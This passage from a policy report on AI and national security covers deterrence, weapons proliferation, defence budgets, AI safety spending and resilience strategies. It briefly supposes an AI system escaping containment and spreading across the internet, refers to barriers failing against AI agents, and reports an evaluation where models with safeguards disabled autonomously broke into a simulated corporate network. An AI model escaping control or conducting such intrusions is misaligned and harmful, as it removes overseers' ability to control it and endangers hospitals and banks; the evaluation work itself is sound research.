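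Denial does not depend on the adversary's state of mind, which is why Schelling said it works even on weeds. For AI, denial means restricting what a system can reach and keeping a reliable way to switch it off. People would have to set up these barriers before the system could get around them, and OpenAI's barriers failed against much weaker agents.

### Weapons in the hands of small groups

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that the most worrying effect of AGI on national security will be the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction and of subversion, not conquest by a rival state. He leaves uncontrolled AI systems out of this ranking and says he has no considered view on them.

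Fearon believes that nuclear deterrence will survive, so a rival with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. Individuals and small groups are harder to restrain. States have mostly avoided using biological and chemical weapons because their enemies could respond in kind, because treaties forbid it, or because a disease might spread to their own people. A person who wants to cause as much death as possible may not care about any of this. If AGI let anyone make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, Fearon thinks it is obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He also expects more laboratory accidents, and perhaps easier access to radiological or even nuclear weapons.

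The number of people who could attack matters as much as their motives. Nuclear deterrence has only had to work on a handful of governments. Suppose instead that 10,000 people have the skill to make some weapon, and that each has a one in a million chance of trying to use it in a given year. That would mean an average of one attempt a century. If AI gives the same ability to 100 million people, the average rises to 100 attempts a year. A threat of punishment that prevented 99% of these attempts would still leave one every year.

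Fearon notes that a small group that knows how to make a chemical or biological weapon must still produce and deliver the agent on a large scale, which is a separate and difficult task that the authorities are more likely to detect. A pathogen that spread by itself would remove much of that difficulty, but experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective one. AGI might also be very good at developing vaccines. The nonproliferation part of the MAIM strategy is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from such groups.

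Fearon uses "subversion" to mean propaganda and influence campaigns that make people distrust their government and one another. He expects AGI to increase suspicion and division, which would make it harder for a society to act together, including on AI itself. Social media has already had some of this effect with little help from AI, so it would be difficult to tell how much AGI had added. He dismisses as fanciful the idea that AGI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted.

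### Hacking for $168

The best recent evidence that AI could give small groups the abilities of a state comes from hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in for the models to find. In April the first model had only just beaten a small, weakly defended network.

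*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 of its runs.

| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
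| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |

At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, $10,000 would pay for about 60 successful runs, which is within reach of almost any criminal gang.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. These models also cannot break into everything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its "Elite" ones.

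So far, AI has made attackers faster more than it has given them new abilities. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to change how fast and widely attackers operate, but not what they want.

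Safeguards on commercial models are a form of denial, and they work only while the most capable models stay with companies that enforce them. If anyone can download a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra and remove its safeguards, the conditions of the institute's test will be more realistic, though real networks will still have people defending them.

### Why rivals have a shared interest

If an American AI system escaped and spread across the internet, Chinese hospitals and banks would be as exposed as American ones. People in both countries would also be equally exposed to a pandemic started by a terrorist. Each government therefore benefits if its rival's laboratories are safe and its rival's criminals cannot get dangerous tools, even if it wants its rival to be weaker in every other way.

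Fearon suggests that the United States and China might cooperate to contain AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to see nuclear nonproliferation as a common interest while they were still pointing missiles at each other. But he expects this to be harder than controlling nuclear materials, because the same AI would have enormous benefits for medicine and science, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden from permitted work.

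Governments themselves hack one another, spread propaganda and sometimes support groups that others call terrorists. The shared interest is therefore strongest for loss of control and pandemics, which no government could confine to its enemies, and weakest for hacking and subversion. Fearon thinks agreements between states will do little to limit propaganda.

As the prisoner's dilemma shows, even a strong shared interest may not be enough to prevent a race.

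### The strategist's dilemma

Suppose a national leader could make the country safer from its rivals by accepting a small risk of a disaster that would kill people everywhere. *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a RAND paper (Cibralic, 2026), analyses such choices using a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone, as the badness of suffering gives anyone a reason to prevent it. An agent-relative reason depends on who someone is, as a parent's duty to a child does. National leaders have an agent-relative duty to protect their own citizens and an agent-neutral duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Nagel thought that both kinds of reason were legitimate and that reasoning could not remove the tension between them.

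Cibralic proposes that a leader apply the two duties in order rather than weigh them against each other. The leader should first rule out strategies with too great a risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm, and may then favour the country's own citizens when choosing among the rest. On this view, a strategy that carried an unacceptable risk of losing control of a superintelligence would be impermissible, however large an advantage it gave Americans.

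This rule is harder to apply when every strategy is risky. A leader might believe that racing has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that holding back has a 15% chance because a careless rival would then win. A strict 5% limit would forbid both. The leader could choose the less dangerous option, but that would mean comparing risks again, using an estimate of the rival's carelessness that is easy to bias.

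For loss of control, a government's duties to its own citizens and to people everywhere also conflict less than they appear to. A 1% chance of a disaster that killed everyone would mean, on average, about 3.4 million American deaths. A president who cared only about Americans would have good reason to avoid that, although one who counted all eight billion people equally would make greater sacrifices to prevent it. The conflict is sharper when most of the victims would be foreigners. For example, a government might release a powerful model whose misuse its own hospitals and companies could withstand but those of poorer countries could not.

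## What security money should buy

A government that faces both hostile rivals and dangers it cannot deter has to divide its security money between them. Nearly all of it now goes to armed forces. A government that expects superintelligence has reason to reconsider both that division and its choice of weapons, though not always reason to spend less on defence.

### What governments spend now

World military spending rose in 2025 for the 11th year in a row and reached 2.5% of world economic output, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. American spending fell by 7.5%, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, but Congress has since approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. The Pentagon has asked for about 42% more for 2027 than for 2026.

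| | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| **World military spending** | $2,887 billion | 2025 |
| **All 32 NATO members** | $1,581 billion | 2025 |
| **United States** | $954 billion | 2025 |
| **China (estimate)** | $336 billion | 2025 |
| **Pentagon budget request** | $1,450 billion | 2027 |
| **AI items in that request** | $48.9 billion | 2027, partly for later years |
| **AI safety worldwide, from all sources** | $0.1–0.2 billion | 2023 |
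| **US AI Safety Institute** | $0.01 billion | 2024 |

In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for armed forces and up to 1.5% for related purposes, such as protecting networks and infrastructure. A researcher quoted in SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) worries that blurring these categories will make it harder to judge what each country's forces can do. But the looser category also lets governments count spending on defences against AI-assisted hacking towards the target.

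The AI items in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) are $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for classified work on "AI-enabled deterrence" and $0.5 billion for projects to speed up the use of AI. Together they make up 3.4% of the whole request. The news site MeriTalk gives a wider figure of $58.5 billion, or 4%, which includes systems that connect commanders with sensors and weapons. Both shares are well above the 1% that Scharre cited in 2025.

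All three AI items belong to a one-time request for $350 billion, separate from the annual budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill, summarized in *Defense, 2027*, would move nearly $69 billion of that request into an annual budget of almost $1.1 trillion. The rest needs separate legislation, so AI funding could end up much smaller.

The two safety figures are the oldest in the table and probably too low by now. But they would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for AI safety spending to come close to what the Pentagon wants for AI alone.

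### Three effects on a defence budget

Weapons ordered now may be obsolete before or soon after they enter service. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine had neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet with explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars and sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions. People designed those boats, but AI that designed weapons could produce such surprises more often.

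AI may also make military hardware cheaper to produce later, which favours waiting. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in its cost by the mid-2030s. His evidence doesn't support a fall that large, but a far smaller one can be enough to justify a delay.

The third effect is a reason to buy now. A country may need its forces most during the transition to superintelligence, when governments that fear falling behind are most tempted to attack. A government that saves its money for the weapons of 2035 might be badly armed if the transition comes in 2029. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make avoiding disaster on the way to AGI its first priority, whatever course the technology takes.

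### A warship with a 30-year life

The Senate committee's bill includes an extra $1.9 billion for a second destroyer. Whether such a ship is a good purchase depends heavily on how likely it is to become obsolete. A simplified example uses these assumptions:

- The ship costs $2 billion and takes five years to build. It then serves for 30 years, from year 6 to year 35.
- Each year of service is worth $100 million to the country, after running costs.
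- If new weapons make the ship obsolete, they do so at the end of year 10, and it is worthless from then on. If it is still useful after year 10, it lasts its full 30 years.
- The navy can instead wait three years, by which time it will know whether the ship would become obsolete, and order it only if not. The ship would still retire after year 35, so waiting costs three years of service.
- A dollar or a year of service counts the same whenever it comes.

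| | 10% chance of obsolescence | 50% chance of obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| **Average years of useful service, if ordered now** | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| **Cost per useful year** | $73 million | $114 million |
| **Net value of ordering now** | $750 million | −$250 million |
| **Net value of waiting three years** | $630 million | $350 million |

The navy should order the ship if the chance of obsolescence is 10%, and wait if it is 50%. The two choices are equally good at about 17%, so waiting can make sense even when obsolescence is unlikely.

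If cheaper production cut the price by more than about 7% over the three years, the navy would do better to wait, even if the chance of obsolescence were only 10%.

A dangerous transition is a reason to order now, because a navy that waits would have no ship in years 6 to 8. At a 50% chance of obsolescence, ordering now is better only if having the ship is worth more than $300 million in each of those years, three times the normal value. If the danger comes in the next five years, neither choice helps, because the ship will not be ready. Missiles that a factory can deliver in two years would be more useful.

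The advantage of waiting in the table comes entirely from what the navy learns. If it knew no more after three years than it does today and bought the ship anyway, waiting would be the worse choice at both 10% and 50%. The example also leaves out a drawback of waiting, which is that a shipyard without orders loses skilled workers. The Pentagon wants $8.7 billion for shipyards and their suppliers in 2027, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

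Superintelligence could arrive within ten years without making the ship obsolete. Someone would have to turn its ideas into weapons and build enough of them, and the navy might be able to refit the ship in response. Scharre expects cooperating swarms of drones to change warfare over several decades. A person who gives superintelligence a 50% chance by 2030 could therefore reasonably give the ship a much lower chance of becoming obsolete, though few would put it at zero.

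Buying cheaper equipment that wears out sooner is another way to limit the loss. Russia has moved towards large numbers of cheaper weapons as its war in Ukraine has continued, according to SIPRI. The Pentagon's request includes $50 million for a medium-sized uncrewed ship, and $2 billion would buy 40 at that price. They could not do everything a destroyer does. But if a fleet of them did the same job for $90 million a year, it would be a worse buy than the destroyer at a 10% chance of obsolescence and a better one at 50%.

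### The Belief-Consistency Letter

These calculations concern what to buy for the armed forces. Lee, in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, asks whether the armed forces should get so much of the money in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

1. A government's spending on each danger should be roughly in proportion to how great it believes the danger to be.
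2. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, while AI safety gets about $0.1 billion. That is a ratio of 8,000 to 1.
3. The government is therefore acting as if military risk were 8,000 times as great as AI risk.
4. If military risk is equivalent to an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the implied chance of such a catastrophe from AI is 0.001%.
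5. Hardly anyone who has studied the question believes the risk is that low.

For the last premise, Lee cites a forecasting tournament with median estimates of 2.1% among forecasters with the best records, 5% among the public and 12% among AI experts. In a separate 2022 survey, AI researchers gave median answers of 5% and 10% to two differently worded questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. All the expert forecasts predate ChatGPT.

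Lee also argues that an official cannot easily hold a risk estimate as low as 0.001%. Suppose the official admits a 0.05% chance that further study would persuade them of the experts' view that the risk is 2%. That possibility alone adds 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001%, to the estimate they should hold today. An official who puts the risk at 0.001% must therefore be at least 99.95% sure that they will never accept the experts' view.

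The letter's budget figures date from 2023 and 2024. The table updates the military figures and shows the result if safety spending had grown tenfold, to $1 billion.

| Military budget | AI safety spending | Ratio | Implied AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion, as in the letter | $0.1 billion | 8,000 to 1 | 0.001% |
| $954 billion, US in 2025 | $0.1 billion | 9,540 to 1 | 0.0008% |
| $954 billion | $1 billion, hypothetical | 954 to 1 | 0.008% |
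| $1,450 billion, US request for 2027 | $1 billion, hypothetical | 1,450 to 1 | 0.006% |

Even after tenfold growth, the implied risk would be about 1/250 of the lowest survey median. The comparison also makes the US government's spending look more balanced than it is, because it sets the US military budget against safety money from the whole world. If only the $10 million budget of the US AI Safety Institute were counted, the ratio of military to safety spending would be about 95,000 to 1.

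When a reader asked where the numbers behind the 0.001% came from, Lee explained that the 8% military risk is an assumed upper limit for a powerful country. A lower military risk would imply an even lower AI risk, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

### Spending where it does most good

The first premise is the weak one. As another reader objected, a government should care about how much an extra dollar reduces a danger, not how large the danger is. Even a likely asteroid strike would justify no spending on prevention if nobody could prevent it.

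Suppose that raising the military budget by 1% cuts military risk by *m* percent, and that raising AI safety spending by 1% cuts AI risk by *a* percent. The benefit of an extra dollar is then proportional to the risk times *m* or *a*, divided by the existing budget. A government gets the greatest total reduction in risk when an extra dollar does equal good in both places, which happens when:

- military budget / AI safety budget = (military risk × *m*) / (AI risk × *a*)

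Lee's rule is the special case in which *m* and *a* are equal, an assumption stated in a footnote to the letter. Under this rule, AI safety should get about $250 billion a year if the military risk is 8% and the AI risk is 2.1%. With the AI experts' estimate of 12%, it should get $1.4 trillion, more than the US military gets. No government could spend that much well in the near future, so the two kinds of spending cannot be equally effective at every scale.

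But the present ratio of 9,540 to 1 requires assuming that *m* is about 2,500 times as large as *a*. Lee replies that it is hard to be that pessimistic about safety spending. If there is a 50% chance that the money works as well as military money, its expected effect is at least half as great. Even if the chance were only 1%, and the money were otherwise useless, the formula would give AI safety about $2.5 billion a year. That is 25 times the letter's figure, but only about 0.25% of the US military budget. The argument for an increase of this size is much stronger than the argument for proportional budgets.

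Military budgets serve purposes besides preventing a catastrophe, such as keeping shipping lanes open and reassuring allies. They also provide jobs in many legislators' districts, and Lee concedes that the letter probably won't move politicians motivated by those jobs. A low safety budget doesn't prove a lack of concern, because a law requiring companies to test their models could greatly reduce the danger at very little cost to the government.

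### Whether there is anything to buy

One sceptical reader said that governments know how to buy military strength but nobody knows how to buy AI safety. Lee answers by imagining a country that learns its enemies have drone swarms that can cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. Its experts disagree about what to do, and every defence they test fails. Lee thinks the country should keep spending a similar amount and explore every possibility, and that it would be strange to cut the military budget a hundredfold because the problem was new.

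The reader replied that "Concrete plans translate into a budget" and that the imaginary country had none. The analogy does support paying for research before anyone has a solution, but research and mass production cost very different amounts. The Pentagon's one-time request now includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, which would help protect more than 250 sites. It can spend so much because it has interceptors and other equipment to buy. AI safety is still mostly at the research stage, where the number of capable people limits how much money is useful.

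When pressed for examples, Lee suggested paying AI companies to secure their networks and to adopt promising but expensive safety methods, funding university research, and teaching the public about the risks. Lee would also set aside a reserve to compensate workers and businesses that depended on dangerous AI if governments ever had to shut it down quickly. Security against hackers is the easiest of these to buy, because companies already know many of the measures they need. The reserve could absorb far more money than research can, and it would make an emergency shutdown easier for politicians to order.

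Another worry is that safety spending would speed up AI. Lee argues that an extra $1 billion for both safety and capabilities would multiply safety spending by five to ten, but raise spending on capabilities by less than 1%. An alarmed government might spend much more on capabilities than on safety. But if it added $46 billion, the amount the Pentagon wants for computing, to the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, the total would rise by about 7%, still a far smaller percentage increase than $1 billion would bring to safety spending.

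Percentages can mislead, though, because some safety research makes models more useful. Training AI on human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. The sensible response is to favour work with little commercial value, such as independent testing and protection against theft, rather than to underfund the whole field.

### Purchases that suit many forecasts

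Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or what it will do, so some strategists look for spending that would be useful in most cases. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six simplified strategies for the United States and ends with several "no-regret" steps that could be the foundation of any of them.

Pascal, in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote, lists the six strategies:

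1. Keep the lead in AI technology.
2. Spread AI quickly through the American economy.
3. Make the United States the hub of the world's AI infrastructure.
4. Keep AI safe at home.
5. Share the benefits among Americans.
6. Share the benefits with the rest of the world.

None of these is mainly about weapons. Mazarr's more recent advice isn't either. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a February 2026 newsletter, lists five steps that he thinks would help a country lead:

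- building expertise in AI within the government
- teaching AI skills throughout society
- using AI and narrowly drawn laws to improve the information people get
- combining AI with reforms that cut bureaucracy
- supporting uses of AI that widen opportunity

Few purchases are free of regret, because the money could always have bought something else. A more practical test is whether a purchase would be useful both if AI progress stalled and if superintelligence arrived soon, and cheap to abandon if it turned out to be a mistake. The table applies that test to some purchases in the 2027 budget plans and to one that costs far less.

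| | If AI progress stalls | If superintelligence arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| **Destroyer** | Useful for 30 years | Possibly obsolete soon after delivery |
| **Munitions for quick delivery** | Useful, since stocks are low | Useful during the transition |
| **Minerals and parts that many weapons need** | Useful | Useful, unless AI finds substitutes |
| **Drones** | Useful, but they age quickly | Old models lose value; factories may adapt |
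| **Government data centres** | Partly wasted | Very useful, though chips age quickly |
| **Secure networks** | Useful against human hackers | Essential, but perhaps not sufficient |
| **Officials who can test AI** | Useful and cheap | Essential and cheap |

Expertise passes the test most easily. Players in RAND's crisis exercises wanted the government to be better at judging claims about AGI, and a government that can do this is less likely to panic or to miss a real danger. It would also know sooner whether to cancel a ship, which is what made waiting valuable in the warship example. A testing institute costs millions of dollars, not billions, so its main constraint is hiring people whom AI companies also want.

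Spending on secure networks is nearly as safe a choice. MeriTalk counts about $20.5 billion for cyber capabilities in the Pentagon's request, though some of that is for attack. Survivable nuclear forces and civil preparedness also make sense under many forecasts, because a country needs them against human enemies anyway.

Weapons purchases are easier to justify when the buyer can change the order later. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary includes $40.6 billion for multi-year contracts to produce nine kinds of munition. Such contracts persuade companies to expand their factories, and the committee thinks the year's military operations showed how small American stocks are. The Pentagon also wants long-term agreements that fix prices. These protect it from inflation, but it would overpay if AI made missiles much cheaper to build. A contract could let the price fall with production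 costs, or let the government switch to a newer design.

Money for drones is better spent on the parts that outlast any one model. The Pentagon wants $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems and $4.5 billion for the software and common connections that let them work together. Software can move to the next generation of drones, but drones stockpiled this year may be of little use in three years.

Data centres are the hardest case. The $46 billion would give the government its own computing for military AI, some of which could also run safety tests. But chips become outdated much faster than ships, and a rival might see the project as part of a bid for dominance. The government could build the buildings and their power supply first, since they would last longer, and buy the chips in stages.

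How a government provides the money affects how easily it can adapt. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that "one-time infusions of cash" cannot produce lasting improvements, and calls for steady annual increases. Steady funding suits shipyards and munitions factories, since few companies will build a production line for a single year's order. Annual budgets also suit computing and drones because Congress can revise them as the technology changes, whereas a large multi-year sum commits the government to plans it made in 2026.

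## Defence by resilience instead of superiority

No country can be sure of building superintelligence first, and rivals might attack a country that seems close to building it. Some strategists therefore want states to rely on resilience, so that they survive the transition to superintelligence whoever leads it.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. A country can safely wait only if enough of its forces will survive. A 1954 RAND study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that too few American bombers might survive, because Soviet aircraft could easily destroy their overseas bases. It recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. Hardened silos and missile submarines later protected American forces further. These changes gave a president time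 to find out whether a warning was real, and they did not require the United States to have more weapons than the Soviet Union.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, so that the rival would not be tempted to use a temporary advantage.

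*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review of the paper, says the proposed protective measures include hardening and dispersing infrastructure, keeping spare capacity and protecting key people. It also describes a new National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military applications abroad, and a Strategic AI Response Agency, which would speed up the development of countermeasures. For example, if a rival started testing a drone swarm that could hunt missile trucks, the centre would try to spot the tests and the agency would try to have decoys and jammers available before the swarm was ready.

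In the earlier bargaining model, a faster recovery could remove the incentive to attack. An attack that delayed the leader by two years gained the attacker 0.27 years' stakes. If spare data centres cut the delay to one year, the attacker would give up 0.5 and get back only about 0.4, so the attack would leave it worse off even if nobody retaliated. This assumes that the leader is offering generous terms for peace, because a rival that expects nothing from peace would still gain from a short delay.

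Rideout differs both from plans to win the race to AGI and from plans to slow AI down. According to the review, the paper argues that a sprint to AGI relies on too many assumptions: that the United States will get there first, that the benefits will come quickly and last, that rivals will not attack in the meantime, and that American society will cope with the disruption. Limits on AI would require other countries' consent, or force, whereas a government can disperse its own data centres without either.

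The review also finds a contradiction in the paper, which criticises MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but proposes an intelligence centre that would have to spot dangerous applications in time to counter them. These two tasks differ more than the review acknowledges. A weapon has to be tested and produced, which is easier to see than progress in a model. Mistakes about weapons are also less dangerous, because preparing for the wrong weapon wastes money, while bombing the wrong data centre may start a war.

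Two of the review's other objections are harder to answer: dispersal, duplication and new agencies may cost more than the paper suggests, and China might see a hardened AI industry as preparation for a bid for dominance. Supporters of MAIM would have the same worry, since the threat of sabotage would not deter a country whose AI industry could withstand it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists protection as the first of three ways to avert an attack, but notes that the more valuable a government thinks early AGI would be, the more it will resent security measures that slow its own laboratories. Governments with the most reason to expect an attack may therefore be especially unwilling to prepare for one.

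### Mutual restraint and a tougher society

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programmes, and improves its ability to detect misuse and trace attacks. Mazarr thinks this intelligence will eventually matter more than reports on rival armed forces.
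3. It keeps investing in AI, so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It makes the whole of society more resilient, with better protected infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, public training and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

The fourth element is the most important and goes well beyond Rideout's focus on the AI industry and new weapons. Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm on their own, rather than a single moment when one country can dominate the rest. Better hospital security might stop an American criminal from using AI to disable a hospital, but bombing Chinese data centres would not.

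Mazarr admits that the promise of restraint is weak by itself because neither government trusts the other enough. Resilience would make it matter less whether the promise held. His third element, not falling behind, is a goal both countries can meet at once, unlike superiority. But it could still cause trouble, because a government that overestimates its rival will speed up to stay level, and its rival may then do the same.

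### Risk management as a competitive advantage

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could help a country win the AI race rather than slow it down. He judges success by the net benefit of AI, meaning what is left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. He expects many accidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that in complex, closely linked systems, small failures combine in ways that nobody can foresee. Companies are now adding autonomous AI agents to such systems, but in a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five of the firms already using AI said they had mature rules for governing agents.

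He divides the competition into a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon to profit from it. The loser of the sprint can learn from the winner's mistakes and does not always have the same debts to repay. In his example, a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower eventually overtakes the winner.

How long that takes depends on how harmful AI is. The table assumes that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the runner-up starts three years late but has 5% lower costs.

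| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Time from the winner's start until the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 90 | 90.5 | 543 years |
| **50** | 50 | 52.5 | 63 years |
| **95** | 5 | 9.75 | About 6 years |
| **103** | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead throughout |

A 5% advantage therefore matters a great deal if AI's costs nearly cancel its benefits, but hardly at all if AI is mostly beneficial. Jackson accepts that resilience is less critical in the better futures, but his illustration uses the two futures in which costs and benefits are close. A country could also reduce its costs by much more than 5%, especially if it avoided a disaster that hit its rival.

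The argument also assumes that the winner of the sprint lets the marathon take place. A country that used its lead to disarm its rivals would not have to worry about their smaller losses from accidents.

### Paying to keep options open

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, compares seven strategies in three families and proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, this strategy starts from the view that nobody yet knows which policy is best, so the United States should spend money now to be able to choose later.

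| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Coexistence** | Dominance | Lead in AI and suppress other countries' projects |
| | Co-development | Build safe superintelligence jointly with others, including China |
| | Preparedness | Coordinate informally, introduce AI in stages and prepare to recover from incidents |
| **Denial** | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
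| | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign projects, destroying them if necessary |
| | Continuity of society | Build hardened, self-sufficient settlements if everything else fails |
| **Acceleration** | Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe |

What RAND calls deterrence here is closer to a campaign of preventive attack, though the threat of one might also deter.

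The best choice depends on five uncertainties: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether a lead in AI can be decisive, and whether one country can suppress another's AI projects. For example, a moratorium is attractive if the danger is close and countries can cooperate, while deterrence can work only if countries can suppress each other's projects.

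Four kinds of investment would keep these choices available: safety research and other work that helps people keep control; tools for monitoring AI and checking compliance with agreements; reform of the security agencies; and preparation of the public, companies and officials, including emergency plans. The first two resemble the prerequisites in an earlier RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people need a way of living with AI that preserves their ability to shape events, and that rival states need enough stability to bring this about.

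A government might pay for tools to check an agreement before it has chosen a policy. Suppose the tools cost $2 billion and take four years to develop, and there is a 10% chance that governments will want an agreement, in which case having the tools would be worth $100 billion. Their expected value is $10 billion, so they would be worth buying even though the money would probably be wasted, unlike no-regret spending. A government that waits until it wants an agreement saves the $2 billion if the need never arises, but otherwise gets the tools four years late.

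The United States cannot keep all the options open at once. Preparing to destroy Chinese projects would make it harder to persuade China to develop AI jointly, and dominance remains an option only if the United States stays ahead. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly follows the acceleration strategy, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes or seatbelts.

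### Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that trying to halt technology in general would do great harm, but that some technologies make it easier to protect people while others make it easier to attack or control them. He therefore wanted governments, companies and donors to speed up the protective ones. The idea builds on what Bostrom called differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Buterin also prefers defences that do not put a central authority in charge of everyone's safety.

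A defensive technology should protect its owner without making the owner freer to attack. One test is whether the owner would be content for its rival to have the technology too.

Cyber defence does fairly well. The hacking test with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, and a company could run the same test against its own network for about as much. The company can then repair what the model finds, and a software maker's single repair can protect millions of customers. But attackers can use the same model, and many hospitals and factories take months to install repairs. If both sides find a flaw on the same day, and the defender needs 60 days to repair it while the attacker needs two to exploit it, the attacker has 58 days to use it. Faster repair may therefore be a better investment than faster discovery. A government that publishes the flaws it finds protects its rivals as well as itself,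 whereas keeping them secret adds to its stock of cyber weapons.

**Vaccines** come closer to being purely defensive. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and production delayed its first authorisation until December. AI that shortened those later stages could save many lives in a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. But a state that had secretly vaccinated its own people would be freer to release a disease, since the risk of infecting them is part of what deters it. Sharing vaccines removes most of the suspicion that a state is preparing such an attack. Better ventilation and air filters raise less suspicion to begin with, because they do not have to match a particular germ.

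**Missile defence** can undermine a rival's deterrent when it protects cities, as Lalwani and Winter-Levy told Rodriguez. If a first strike destroyed 90% of a rival's 1,000 warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of the rest, only ten would get through. Interceptors that protect only missile silos help their owner retaliate but leave its cities exposed to retaliation. The 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile systems at first let each superpower defend its capital and one missile field.

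At a summit in 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, since the United States would not even share milking machines. Sharing the technology might have made it less threatening, but Gorbachev had no reason to believe the United States would do so.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters less if they all arrive at once. Buterin acknowledged in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that speeding up defences may not be enough if superintelligence is only a few years away. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power temporarily.

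### Armies that cannot invade

Some European strategists had already tried to apply this reasoning to whole armies. In the 1970s and 1980s, advocates of non-offensive defence wanted forces that could resist an invasion but could not carry one out. This would have put Europe in what Jervis called the doubly stable case. The German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed covering West Germany with small infantry units, each armed with anti-tank missiles and defending an area it knew well. Such a force would have had few tanks to attack with and no large concentrations of troops for Soviet nuclear weapons to hit.

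The Danish researchers Anders Boserup and Bjørn Møller wrote of mutual defensive superiority, in which each side's defence is stronger than the other side's attack:

- *D₁* > *A₂* and *D₂* > *A₁*

Two countries with equal armies are not necessarily safe from each other. If both have an attacking strength of 120 and a defensive strength of 100, either could conquer the other by moving first. If both replace tanks with mines and anti-tank missiles, so that attack falls to 60 and defence rises to 110, neither could. If only one does, its defence of 110 still faces an attack of 120, so it remains in danger. A country that converts its forces when the other does not therefore has to gain a lot of defensive strength from the change.

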